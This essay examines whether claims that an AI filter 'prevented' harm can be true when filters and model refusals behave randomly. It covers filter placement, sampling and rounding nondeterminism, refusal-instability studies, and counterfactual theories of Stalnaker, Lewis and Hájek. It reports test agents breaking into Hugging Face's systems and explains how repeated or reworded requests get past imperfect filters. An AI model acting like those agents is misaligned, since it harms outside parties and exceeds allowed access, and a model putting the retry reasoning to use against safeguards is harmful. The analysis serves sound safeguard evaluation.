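# Would the harm have happened without the filter? Counterfactual claims about AI safeguards that work only some of the time

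## Filters, refusals and claims about what would have happened

A safeguard on an AI system is any measure a developer takes to stop harmful use of it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, rely mostly on two safeguards. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, and they add filters (also called "classifiers" or "guards"), which are separate components that read a request or an answer and can block it. Both safeguards fail unpredictably some of the time. A filter may block a request on one run and pass the identical request on the next, and a model may answer a question it declined the day before.

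This problem affects ordinary claims about filters. Suppose a filter blocks a request for help with malware, and someone at the company says the harm would have occurred without the filter. The model never processed the request, and it might have refused on its own. If its refusal was a matter of chance, the claim is about a chance event that never took place.

### The path of a request

An application sends the user's text to the developer's servers, usually with some standing instructions, and the model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In most chat products, the user sees the reply as it is written. A filter can check the input before it reaches the model, the reply while the model is writing it, or the finished reply before it reaches the user.

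A filter placed before the model checks only the request. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a defence for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) in which a second language model acts as this filter, judging whether a request falls within the agent's job. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, however, the input filter starts at the same time as the model by default. This saves time, but the model may already have run a tool when the filter trips. Developers can change a setting so that the filter finishes before the model starts. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, a user whose input fails the check gets a preset message, and the service discards the model's inference.

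A filter that runs while the model writes has to judge unfinished text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter, trained at Anthropic, that estimates after every token the probability that the complete answer will turn out harmful. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the output. *PGuard* (2026) scores the risk of the text so far from the guarded model's own internal state, using the same computation that predicts the next token. The operator then decides whether a high score leads to a report, an interruption or an attempt to steer the answer elsewhere. The user keeps whatever arrived before an interruption. A filter can also flag an answer correctly and still not stop it. In one test by Sharma and colleagues, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

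The last position is after the model, where the filter can read the complete answer. *Persona Guardrail* has a second check there. Many services filter at more than one position. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, for example, describes a system that runs both the prompt and the completion through a set of classification models.

A filter's position determines what evidence remains after a block. If the filter checks the model's finished output, anyone with access to the log can read what the user would have received. If it interrupts the model partway through, only a fragment of the output remains. Claims about what would have happened are hardest to assess when the filter blocks the prompt, because there is then no record of how the model would have responded unless the two ran in parallel.

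A blocked request may still get an answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how customers can have a declined request retried automatically on another Claude model. Depending on the policy area, a flagged request may go to a less capable model or get no answer. "The filter blocked it" can therefore mean that the user got either no answer or a weaker model's reply.

### The model's own refusal

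A refusal is the model itself declining to answer because of its training, without any separate component taking part. Developers' labels don't always follow this distinction. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a stop by a classifier carries the machine-readable label "refusal", while a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic's billing guide for Claude Fable 5 also describes classifier blocks as "distinct from model refusals", but according to that guide both arrive under the same label. Anyone who counts refusals in a log first has to find out whether the model or a classifier produced them.

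The more often a model refuses harmful requests itself, the smaller the share of a filter's blocks that prevent a harmful answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safeguards on the company's Astra model, lists trained refusals and system-level classifiers as separate layers. It reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, which use prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the same filter were placed in front of both models and blocked a representative sample of those requests. Sol would not have refused 41% of the blocked requests, compared with 8.5% for Astra, so most of the blocks in front of Astra would stop requests that the model would have refused anyway.

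A request that is blocked once won't always be blocked again, either. Anthropic warns customers that re-sending a refused request to the same model "usually results in another refusal".

### Counterfactual, chance, determinate

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses two sentences to distinguish it from a plain conditional, which is about what is actually the case. The plain conditional "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody killed Kennedy. The counterfactual "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false as far as anyone knows, since Oswald seems to have acted alone. The two are also easy to confuse when reading a log file. If the log records that something stopped a request, we can safely say that if the filter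 didn't stop it, another safeguard did. It doesn't follow that another safeguard would have stopped the request if the filter hadn't.

"Would" also differs from "might". After a block, hardly anyone will deny that the model might otherwise have complied, so the dispute is over whether it would have.

Counterfactuals matter because causal claims depend on them. If Suzy throws a rock and a window shatters, her throw seems to have caused the shattering because the window would have stayed whole without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea. Most specialists now think the simple version needs repair, but even its critics accept that they have to account for the connection between causation and counterfactuals. The claim that a filter prevented a harm is causal, and the obvious way to defend it is to argue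 that the harm would have happened without the filter.

Chance here means the objective probability of an outcome on one occasion, not how strongly someone believes in it. While a fair coin is in the air, its chance of landing heads is one half. Once it lies under someone's palm, the outcome is settled. A person who hasn't looked will still give heads a probability of one half, but that number now describes only their ignorance.

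A statement is determinate if it is either true or false, whether or not anyone can find out which. "The number of grains of rice in this jar is even" is determinate even if nobody ever counts them. Philosophers still argue over whether "had I tossed the coin, it would have landed heads" is determinate.

### Three claims

Suppose a guard dog barks at most strangers but not all. A man climbs the fence, hears barking and leaves, and the owner says, "If the dog hadn't barked, he would have broken in." The owner is making a prevention claim. The equivalent claim for AI, made after a filter blocks something, is that the harm would have occurred without the filter.

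On another night the man breaks in although the dog is in the yard, and a neighbour says, "He would have got in without a dog, too." This is a no-difference claim. Someone makes the same kind of claim about a filter when harm occurred while the filter was running and they think it would have occurred without it.

Suppose a burglar breaks in while the dog is at the vet, and someone says, "If the dog had been home, he wouldn't have got in." This is a failure claim. With an AI filter, a failure claim follows harm that occurred when the filter was either absent or silent, meaning that it was running but let the request pass. If the filter was silent, the claim is that it would have caught the request on another run.

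All three have the same grammar, and people tend to say them with the same confidence, but they leave different things unknown, as the numbers below show.

### Who says such things, and why

The most prominent recent claim that safeguards would have prevented a harm comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, agents it was testing on ExploitGym, an evaluation of skill at exploiting software flaws, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had run the evaluation without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that, based on retrospective testing, it believed its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident".

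The evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which is worded more modestly. According to the report, the production filters "would have flagged" the high-risk outputs as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript the investigators tested. The monitoring system OpenAI has since deployed would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

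Running a filter over recorded transcripts is decent evidence of what the filter does with those texts. The claim that it would have "prevented" harm also requires that each flag would have led to a block, that the agents would not have found a way around the blocks, and, for the monitoring system, that whoever was paged would have acted in time. "Most of the dangerous actions" also means that the reviewer missed some. OpenAI may well be right, but the transcripts record how the agents behaved when nothing blocked them, and don't show how they would have responded to the safeguards.

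According to the same report, the models' propensity to compromise outside infrastructure could fall to less than one percent of its baseline with the system prompt and software of OpenAI's coding product in place. This claim is about rates over many runs, so it can be correct whatever one thinks about the single incident.

Developers need such claims because safeguards have drawbacks. Sharma and colleagues reported in early 2025 that their classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In return, the guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in the classifiers' training data, compared with 14% for the unguarded system. This comparison justifies the filter as a policy, but it doesn't show whether any particular block prevented harm.

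Evaluators use similar language. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to first state requirements, such as that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyber attacks with the model, and then document evidence from tests of the safeguards, together or individually. "Prevent" is a causal verb, so anyone judging the evidence needs some idea of what would happen without the safeguards to compare it with.

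A court deciding whether a missing precaution caused an injury commonly asks whether the injury would have happened if the precaution had been taken. When the precaution is an AI filter, the injured party argues that it would have prevented the injury, and the defendant replies that it would have missed the request anyway. The court must decide who pays even if neither side can honestly offer more than a probability.

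### An example with numbers

Suppose a system has an input filter that finishes before the model starts, and someone sends it a harmful request with fixed wording. The filter blocks this request with probability 0.9 each time someone sends it. If the request gets through, the model complies with probability 0.3 and refuses with probability 0.7. If the filter blocks the request, no model receives it. "Harm" here means that the system delivers a harmful answer, whatever the user then does with it.

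We also assume that the two safeguards are independent, so the chance that the model would comply on a given run is the same whether or not the filter blocks that run. Real safeguards may violate this, since a disguise that gets a request past the filter may also get the model to comply. With the filter on, harm requires the filter to miss and the model to comply, so under independence its chance is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

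| Outcome | Chance with the filter | Chance without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks the request | 0.90 | none |
| The request reaches the model, which refuses | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| The system delivers a harmful answer | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The filter cuts the chance of harm to a tenth, which is an excellent result. Now suppose that it blocks a request and the developer makes the prevention claim. The only open question is what the model would have done without the filter. The chance of compliance was only 0.3, so a refusal was more likely. Even when a filter is very good, then, the prevention claim can be more likely wrong than right each time it is made (if it is right or wrong at all).

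In a failure claim, the unknown is the filter's behaviour rather than the model's. Suppose the filter was off and the model complied. The filter would have blocked the request with a probability of 0.9. The same probability applies if the filter was on and let the request through, provided that a second run would have been independent of the first. The failure claim therefore has much stronger support than the prevention claim did, although it is still not certain.

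The no-difference claim is stranger. The filter passed the request and the model complied. Without the filter, the request would still have reached the model. If we assume the model would have complied again, harm was certain, but if we sample its response afresh, the chance of harm drops to 0.3. The table doesn't show which assumption is right.

Finally, suppose 1,000 people send the request and the filter blocks 900 of the requests. If those 900 had reached the model, we would expect about 270 harmful answers and 630 refusals, but no one could tell from the logs which requests would have produced the harmful answers. Is there still a fact about which ones they are, so that the prevention claim is true of some blocks and false of others? Or does the claim have no truth value when made about a single block? And what can an evaluator measure about the filter, whichever answer is correct?

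## Where the randomness in filters and refusals comes from

The numerical example gave the filter a 0.9 probability of blocking the request and the model a 0.3 probability of complying. Computers usually do the same thing when given the same input, so we need to explain why either component would behave differently on identical text. The explanation also affects what the 0.9 and the 0.3 mean. They are chances in the strict sense only if nothing beforehand, including hidden details, settled the outcome. Otherwise they describe our ignorance, as with the coin under someone's palm.

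### Sampling and the seed

Much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the way the software picks each token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, go through the procedure. The model first computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides the scores by a number T, called the temperature, and turns the results into probabilities:

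p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. In the tutorial's example with four candidate tokens, the top one has a probability of 0.87 at temperature 0.5, 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.45 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software normally takes the top token. At any positive temperature it gives each token a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as the token's probability, draws a random number from that interval, and selects the token whose stretch contains the number.

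Suppose a reply can open with "I can't" (probability 0.7) or "Sure" (0.3), and a random number between 0 and 1 determines which. A draw of 0.65 starts a refusal, while 0.75 starts a harmful answer. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a small difference in the first draw can decide the whole reply.

The draws normally come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. As Hydari and Iqbal show, two copies of a model with the same weights, text, arithmetic and generator state must produce the same answer, because at each step they compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and so pick the same token. Ordinary sampling is therefore not chance in the strict sense, and someone who knew the seed and the other inputs could work out in advance whether the model would refuse.

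Strict chance could still enter through the seed. The seed can be a fixed number, a clock reading, or a value taken from physical noise that the operating system collects from the hardware. Only the noise is a plausible source of strict chance, and even that may come from a deterministic process too complicated to predict.

An evaluator can replay a recorded seed, but there may be no seed if an input filter blocked the request. If the server draws a new seed for each run, it never drew one for the run that the filter prevented. If it uses one generator for all requests, the blocked run would have used the generator's next number, but another user's request has probably used that number since.

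### Rounding errors and other people's requests

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw but not all of the variation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large Qwen model at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

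The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long addition depends slightly on the order of the steps. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, handle several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

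The output therefore depends partly on other users' requests. As Thinking Machines Lab points out, the server's computation is deterministic given all the requests it is processing, but no user sees the others' requests. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that outputs also differ between GPUs, even with the same model, prompt and software.

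Rounding may also matter at positive temperatures, since it shifts the token probabilities, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes. A recorded seed is then not quite enough to reproduce an answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a test of thousands of completions from OpenAI's API, in which answers generated with fixed seeds still diverged occasionally, at a small number of token positions.

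Developers can remove these rounding differences if they accept slower models. In the lab's speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of its two deterministic versions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that another team later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. The rounding differences involve strict chance only if the timing of other people's requests does.

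Hydari and Iqbal list further causes unrelated to arithmetic, such as a new model version or a component that times out. If the developer has set the system to continue when a filter check takes too long, the same request may get through on a busy afternoon and be blocked at night.

### Fixed filters and random checks

Many filters have almost no randomness of their own. A typical classifier computes a score from the text and blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. The same text gets the same score, apart from small rounding differences, which matter only when the score is almost exactly at the threshold.

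Such a filter can still give different results on the same request if it reads the model's answer, because the answer varies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define the risk of a request in this way. If c is the request, x an answer sampled from the model and h a fixed classifier that returns 1 for a harmful answer, then

risk(c) = P[h(x; c) = 1]

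All the randomness here is in x. In their work, h is a judge that scores test results, but an output filter has the same structure. If an output filter stops a given request 90% of the time, then 90% of the model's sampled answers to that request score above the threshold. Our example assumed independence, which fails here because whether the filter blocks an answer depends on what the model wrote.

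The input filter in our example receives the same text each time. A threshold classifier would block that text either every time or never, except in the rare case of a borderline score. If the filter really has a 0.9 chance of blocking the text on each call, the variation must come from something else. For example, the filter may be a language model, as in *Persona Guardrail*, and sample its verdict at a positive temperature.

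Another source of randomness is that the operator checks only part of the traffic. Suppose a thorough but expensive filter catches our request whenever it runs, and the operator runs it on a random 90% of requests to save money. Each attempt then has a 0.9 probability of being blocked. Software would usually select the requests with a pseudo-random generator, or by scrambling each request's ID number according to a fixed rule. Both methods are deterministic, so random checks are no more likely to involve strict chance than sampling is. But whether the operator selects requests or accounts makes a large practical difference. Selecting requests gives every attempt a new 0.9 probability of being blocked, whereas selecting accounts leaves 10% of users unchecked however often they try.

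### Two meanings of "blocks 90%"

"The filter blocks 90% of harmful requests" can mean two things. It may describe a per-call probability, meaning the filter has a 0.9 probability of blocking any given harmful request each time someone sends it. Or it may describe a block rate, meaning the filter blocks 90% of the requests in some set. A filter with a per-call probability of 0.9 for every request has an expected block rate of 90%, but so does a filter that always blocks the same nine requests in a set of ten and never blocks the tenth.

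A test that sends each request once can't distinguish these two filters. Most published figures, including the 95% from Sharma and colleagues, are averages over many prompts, so either kind of filter could have produced them.

The difference can determine whether a failure claim is true. Suppose a filter let a harmful request through, and the claim is that a second run would have blocked it. If the filter has a 0.9 probability of blocking the request on each call, the claim is probably right. If the filter always blocks some requests and never blocks others, this request is one it never blocks, so the claim is false.

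The same applies to the model when someone claims that the filter prevented harm. If the model always complies with the same 30% of requests and always refuses the rest, then for each blocked request there is a definite answer to whether it would have complied, even if nobody knows it. The philosophical puzzle about chance arises only for requests that the model sometimes complies with and sometimes refuses.

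### Fifty tries at the same request

The two filters also perform very differently when someone keeps trying. Let p be the probability that one try produces a harmful answer, so that the try ends without harm with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, we can multiply these probabilities, and k tries all end without harm with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one harmful answer is therefore

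1 − (1 − p)^k

In our example, p is 0.03 if the filter blocks each call with probability 0.9. The probability of at least one success in fifty independent tries is then 1 − 0.97^50, or about 0.78.

If the filter always blocks a particular 90% of requests and never blocks the rest, and we don't know which group our request belongs to, the probability that it blocks all fifty tries is 0.9. Otherwise all fifty reach the model, which almost certainly complies at least once (with probability 1 − 0.7^50). The overall probability that the model complies at least once is therefore about 0.10.

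| Tries | The filter blocks with probability 0.9 on every call | The filter always blocks 90% of requests and never blocks 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

Real filters probably fall in between: they nearly always block some requests, almost never block others, and sometimes block the rest. If the filter still blocks 90% of attempts on average and the model still complies with probability 0.3, the chance that a request succeeds at least once in fifty tries must lie between 0.10 and 0.78. Uneven filters let fewer requests succeed because their misses are concentrated on requests that would succeed even if the filter missed them less often. For example, a request that the filter misses half the time is already almost certain to succeed within fifty tries, so missing it every time adds almost nothing.

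The figure of 0.10 applies when the person sends the same wording each time. Someone who keeps rewriting the request may eventually find a version that the filter never blocks.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same and that no try affects another. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) also relies on independence, but calls it a practical approximation. Temporary server conditions or rate limits may link the outcomes of different tries. A developer who closes an account after ten blocked requests deliberately makes later tries depend on earlier ones.

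With many queries, the expected number of harmful answers is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one, which is what the formula gives. Angell and colleagues correctly point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of harm, produce one harmful answer a day on average. But their footnote treats this average as approximately equal to 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 0.63 here. About 37% of days would have no harmful answer.

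### What repeated sampling has found

Most safety tests send each prompt once or a few times, but some recent work has measured how much refusals vary. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested 876 harmful prompts on four openly available models that are small by current standards (7 to 12 billion parameters). Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. Another language model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the answers to between 18% and 28% of prompts did not all get the same label.

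This makes refusals look less stable than they are, because a single odd answer out of 20 is enough for a prompt to count, and many of the changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The instability was concentrated in certain topics. For 89% of the copyright prompts, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were that unstable. All the prompts were direct requests, so the results may not apply to jailbreaks.

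At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts changed label. Rounding probably explains part of this, but some of it was noise from the judge. For some prompts, all five answers were byte-for-byte identical, yet the judge gave them different labels. This accounts for at least 9 of the 81 label changes at temperature 0 for Qwen 2.5, one of the models.

Much rarer failures appear with more samples. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful queries, without jailbreaks, to five small open models and collected 10,000 answers per query at temperature 1. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each query once at temperature 0, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. Over the 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The figures for Olmo 3 7B were 0.3% and 17.9%. So many requests that a model seems to always refuse have a small probability of getting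 a harmful answer.

Judge errors could inflate these numbers. If a judge wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 on average, then with 10,000 answers per query it will flag at least one for about 63% of queries, even if the model never complies. Olmo's much lower figure suggests the judge errs less often than that, unless it makes more mistakes on other models' answers. Sampling also can't prove that a model never complies. A request with a 3-in-10,000 probability of a harmful answer would still have a 5% chance of producing none in 10,000 tries.

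Drawing that many samples takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They change the model's internal activations so that it writes harmful answers more often, sample from this altered model, and then correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. This lets them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that ordinary rewording of a prompt can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a per-call probability measured for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

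Broadwater tested about 90 prompts on four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 100 runs per prompt at temperature 0 and fewer at higher temperatures. All four models failed some of the time, but Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure too. OpenAI's smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, failed in 7.8% of runs at temperature 0, but only 1.3% of its answers were harmful.

A companion paper, Broadwater's (2026) *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, is more useful for telling the two meanings of "90%" apart. It reports that 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model produced no failures in three runs, while several prompts failed all three times. Most of the prompts in Larsen's study also kept the same label in all 20 runs. Models therefore seem to handle most requests the same way nearly every time and a minority inconsistently.

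### How steady are the filters themselves?

None of these studies ran a stand-alone filter repeatedly on the same text, and none covers current frontier models, since even GPT-4o dates from 2024. Larsen's check on the judge comes closest to measuring a filter, because the judge is a language model that reads a text and gives a verdict, much as some filters do. The judge ran at a temperature of 1, which allows its verdicts to vary. When Larsen compared its labels on pairs of identical answers, they differed for 0.44% of the pairs from Llama and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5.

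If a filter blocked every request with a per-call probability of 0.9, two calls on the same request would give different verdicts 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, far more often than this judge's did. If real filters are as steady as this judge, a filter that "blocks 90%" is closer to one that always blocks most requests and never blocks the rest. This is weak evidence, because most of the answers given to the judge were refusals and probably easy to label, whereas a filter must classify requests that people have disguised on purpose. Developers could measure this for their own filters by sending each test request 20 times instead of once, and publish how often the verdict changed.

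## Does an untossed coin have an outcome? Stalnaker, Lewis and Hájek

In our numerical example, the filter stops the request before it reaches a model that has a 0.3 chance of complying. Suppose the server draws its seeds from strictly random physical noise and never drew one for the blocked request. Would the model have complied?

Philosophers usually discuss this question with coins. Alan Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, quotes two stories by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about Tweedledee and Tweedledum. In the first, the twins toss a fair coin and someone runs off with it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads, and Tweedledum tails. Neither has any reason for his belief, but one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and the twins argue about how it would have landed. Here Stalnaker feels little inclination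 to say that one of them must be right. He says that neither counterfactual is true unless some fact makes it true.

An output filter blocks an answer the model has already finished, which is like a coin that has already landed. An input filter blocks the request before the model can answer, like a thief who takes the coin before the toss. Stalnaker, Lewis and Hájek agree that nothing makes "the model would have complied" true in the second case, but they disagree about whether that makes it false.

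### Closest worlds

Stalnaker and Lewis both explain counterfactuals with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. To find out what would have happened if someone had dropped a glass, we consider worlds that differ from ours only as much as the dropping requires. We ignore worlds in which a wizard has made the glass unbreakable. Let A stand for "the filter was off" and C for "the model complied", and write A > C for "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". Then, in the simplest version,

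A > C is true if and only if C is true in all the closest worlds where A is true

Lewis's full definition also covers cases with no closest world. For example, there is no closest world in which a shorter person is over seven feet tall, because whatever height we pick, another is closer to seven feet. Lewis therefore requires only that some world with both A and C is closer than any world with A but without C. (He also counts A > C as true if A is impossible.) The simple version is enough for our example.

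The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the priorities that Lewis set out in 1979 for judging which worlds are closest to ours. The first is to avoid large violations of the laws of nature. The second is to match our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is to avoid even small violations of those laws. Approximate resemblance in particular facts has "little or no importance".

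Two worlds in which the filter was off can both match ours until the moment when it would have stopped the request. The model then complies in one and refuses in the other. Both outcomes had a chance above zero, so neither world violates a law of nature.

The refusing world resembles the actual world in that the user gets no harmful answer. If this made it closer than the complying world, it would always be true after a block that the model would have refused, even if it complies with chance 0.99. Hájek makes the same point with a coin wired to a Doomsday machine, which destroys the world if the coin lands tails. A world with heads resembles ours far more, but this is no reason to think that the coin would land heads. Lewis uses his last priority to avoid such results. Hájek replies that approximate resemblance must then count for nothing at all, since even a little would break the tie. We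 will assume that it counts for nothing, so the complying and refusing worlds are equally close.

### Indeterminate or false

Stalnaker's theory starts from the assumption that there is always a single closest world. In that world the model either complies or doesn't, so one of the two counterfactuals must be true:

(A > C) or (A > not C)

This principle is called conditional excluded middle. It seems to conflict with Stalnaker's own verdict on the twins, since it implies that the coin either would have landed heads or wouldn't have.

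He reconciles the two with a technique called supervaluation. When several worlds tie for closest, a statement is true if it comes out true on every way of breaking the tie, false if it comes out false on every way, and indeterminate otherwise. "The model would have complied" comes out true if we select a complying world and false if we select a refusing one, so it is indeterminate, and so is "the model would have refused". But "either it would have complied or it would have refused" comes out true whichever world we select, so it is true.

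An "either/or" statement can therefore be true even when neither half is true. We accept something similar for vague words. If a man's hair is thinning, it may be indeterminate whether he is bald, but he is certainly either bald or not bald.

Lewis allows several worlds to tie as closest, and he counts a counterfactual as true only if it holds in all of them. Here, some of the closest worlds contain a refusal and others contain a harmful answer, so "the model would have complied" and "the model would have refused" are both false. "Either it would have complied or it would have refused" is false too, so Lewis rejects conditional excluded middle. He accepts both "might" statements, because he defines "it might have complied" as "it is not the case that it would not have complied".

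This difference affects how someone can deny a prevention claim. If a developer says that the model would have complied without the filter and a critic denies this, conditional excluded middle commits the critic to saying that the model would have refused. The critic has no more evidence for that than the developer had for the first claim. On Lewis's theory, the critic can reject both claims.

The probabilities people assign seem to support Stalnaker's view. Most people would give "the model would have complied" a probability of 0.3 and "the model would have refused" 0.7. These add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the claims is true. If both were plainly false, anyone who understood the set-up should give each a probability of zero. Kocurek's *Does Chance Undermine Would?* raises a related problem for theories that reject conditional excluded middle, and notes that recent work has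 strongly supported the principle.

A follower of Lewis can answer that 0.3 is the chance the model would have had of complying, not the probability that a counterfactual is true. Supervaluation doesn't obviously explain the numbers either. It makes the claim that the model would have complied indeterminate, whether the chance of compliance is 0.3 or 0.999, as long as the model refuses in at least one of the closest worlds.

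### Nearly impossible answers

Under Lewis's rule, a single exception among the closest worlds makes a counterfactual false. The sampling formula gives every token a probability above zero at any positive temperature, so unless the software discards the least likely tokens, a model has a minute chance of answering a request for a pancake recipe with working malware. Suppose nobody sent such a request today. Under Lewis's rule, "If someone had asked for a pancake recipe, the model would not have written malware" is false if even one of the closest worlds contains the malware, although the sentence seems obviously true.

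Lewis's solution was the quasi-miracle, an outcome that breaks no law but in which chance events "seem to conspire to produce a pattern". A quasi-miracle makes a world less similar to ours, so that world isn't among the closest. Hundreds of very unlikely tokens that happen to form a working program would presumably count as one. Low probability alone isn't enough, because the exact wording of any long pancake recipe is also extremely improbable.

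Hájek finds this unclear. Whether a coincidence is remarkable seems to depend on what people find surprising, while the laws of nature contain only chances. A fair coin is just as likely to land heads 100 times in a row as to produce any particular mixed sequence of the same length.

The idea also has strange consequences when there are many trials. A run of 100 heads is remarkable, so Lewis would say that if someone tossed a fair coin 100 times, it would not land heads every time. If there were 10³² series of 100 tosses, the same reasoning would apply to each, implying that none would be all heads, even though we should expect about 79 to be. Hájek, crediting the philosopher John Hawthorne, points out that a world with that many tosses and no remarkable runs would itself be remarkable.

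Another philosopher, Robert Williams, tried to replace "remarkable" with a more precise notion of an atypical sequence. Hájek objects that this makes it true by the meaning of "would" that a coin tossed many times would give a typical sequence, when it might not.

Even if these problems can be solved, quasi-miracles don't help with most claims about filters. If a filter misses one request in a thousand, a single miss isn't remarkable. Worlds with such a miss remain among the closest, so on Lewis's theory "the filter would have blocked this request" is still false.

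### Why Hájek thinks most counterfactuals are false

Hájek disagrees with Stalnaker about the twins whose coin was never tossed, and thinks both twins are wrong. In his view, the set-up determines the chance of heads, but nothing determines how the coin would have landed. If something did, the toss would not be a matter of chance.

Hájek's main argument that the "would" claim is false rather than indeterminate relies on the word "might". After our block, it is definitely true that the model might have refused. "It might have refused, and it would have complied" sounds like a contradiction, and Hájek thinks it is one, because "might" leaves open a possibility that "would" rules out. Since the "might" statement is true, the "would" statement must be false. People also tend to withdraw a "would" claim when someone convinces them that things might have gone differently.

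The argument applies whenever the chance of a different outcome is above zero. According to quantum mechanics, a person who jumps has a tiny chance of not coming down. Hájek concludes that "if I jumped, I would come down" is false, and that most of the counterfactuals people use every day are false too.

Hájek also has an argument that doesn't need strict chance, which matters here because ordinary sampling is deterministic once the seed and other inputs are fixed. "If the filter had been off" doesn't specify a seed. Suppose 30% of the possible seeds lead to compliance and the rest to refusal. Then the "if" part means "if the server had run the request with seed 1, or seed 2, or seed 3, and so on". Hájek compares this with "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy". This is false because Baghdad isn't in Italy, and adding Naples and Venice to the list doesn't make it true. In the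 same way, one seed that leads to refusal is enough to make the prevention claim false.

This way of treating lists has a well-known counterexample. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Spain stayed neutral in the Second World War but preferred the Axis to the Allies. It seems true that if Spain had joined either side, it would have joined the Axis, although one item on the list, joining the Allies, doesn't fit. The example works because Spain was closer to joining the Axis than the Allies. No seed is closer to being used than another, unless an earlier event had settled which one the server would use. Hájek's argument therefore seems sound for seeds, even if it fails for Spain.

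### Ten thousand requests

A natural reply is that a very high chance should be enough to make a counterfactual true. Suppose a developer's filter is off for a day, during which 10,000 harmful requests reach the model. When the filter is on, it misses each harmful request with chance 0.001, independently of the others. Someone picks out one request that led to harm and makes the failure claim that if the filter had been on, it would have blocked this request. The filter would have had a 0.999 chance of blocking it, so on this view the claim is true.

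Hájek has an argument against this, originally about a biased coin. Suppose we accept the rule that whatever would have had a chance above 0.99 would have happened. The failure claim is then true of each request, since all had the same chance.

The next step uses a principle called agglomeration: if A > B and A > C are both true, then A > (B and C) is true. If it would have rained and it would have been windy, then it would have been rainy and windy. Applied to all 10,000 failure claims, agglomeration gives the result that the filter would have blocked every request. But the chance of that is only

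0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

We would expect about ten misses. The chance of at least one miss is about 0.999955, which is also above 0.99, so the same rule implies that the filter would have missed at least one request. The filter can't both block all the requests and miss one, so we have to give up either the rule or agglomeration.

A stricter threshold doesn't remove the contradiction. For any threshold t below 1, we can imagine a filter that blocks each request with a chance p above t, and then choose a number of requests n large enough that 1 − p^n is also above t.

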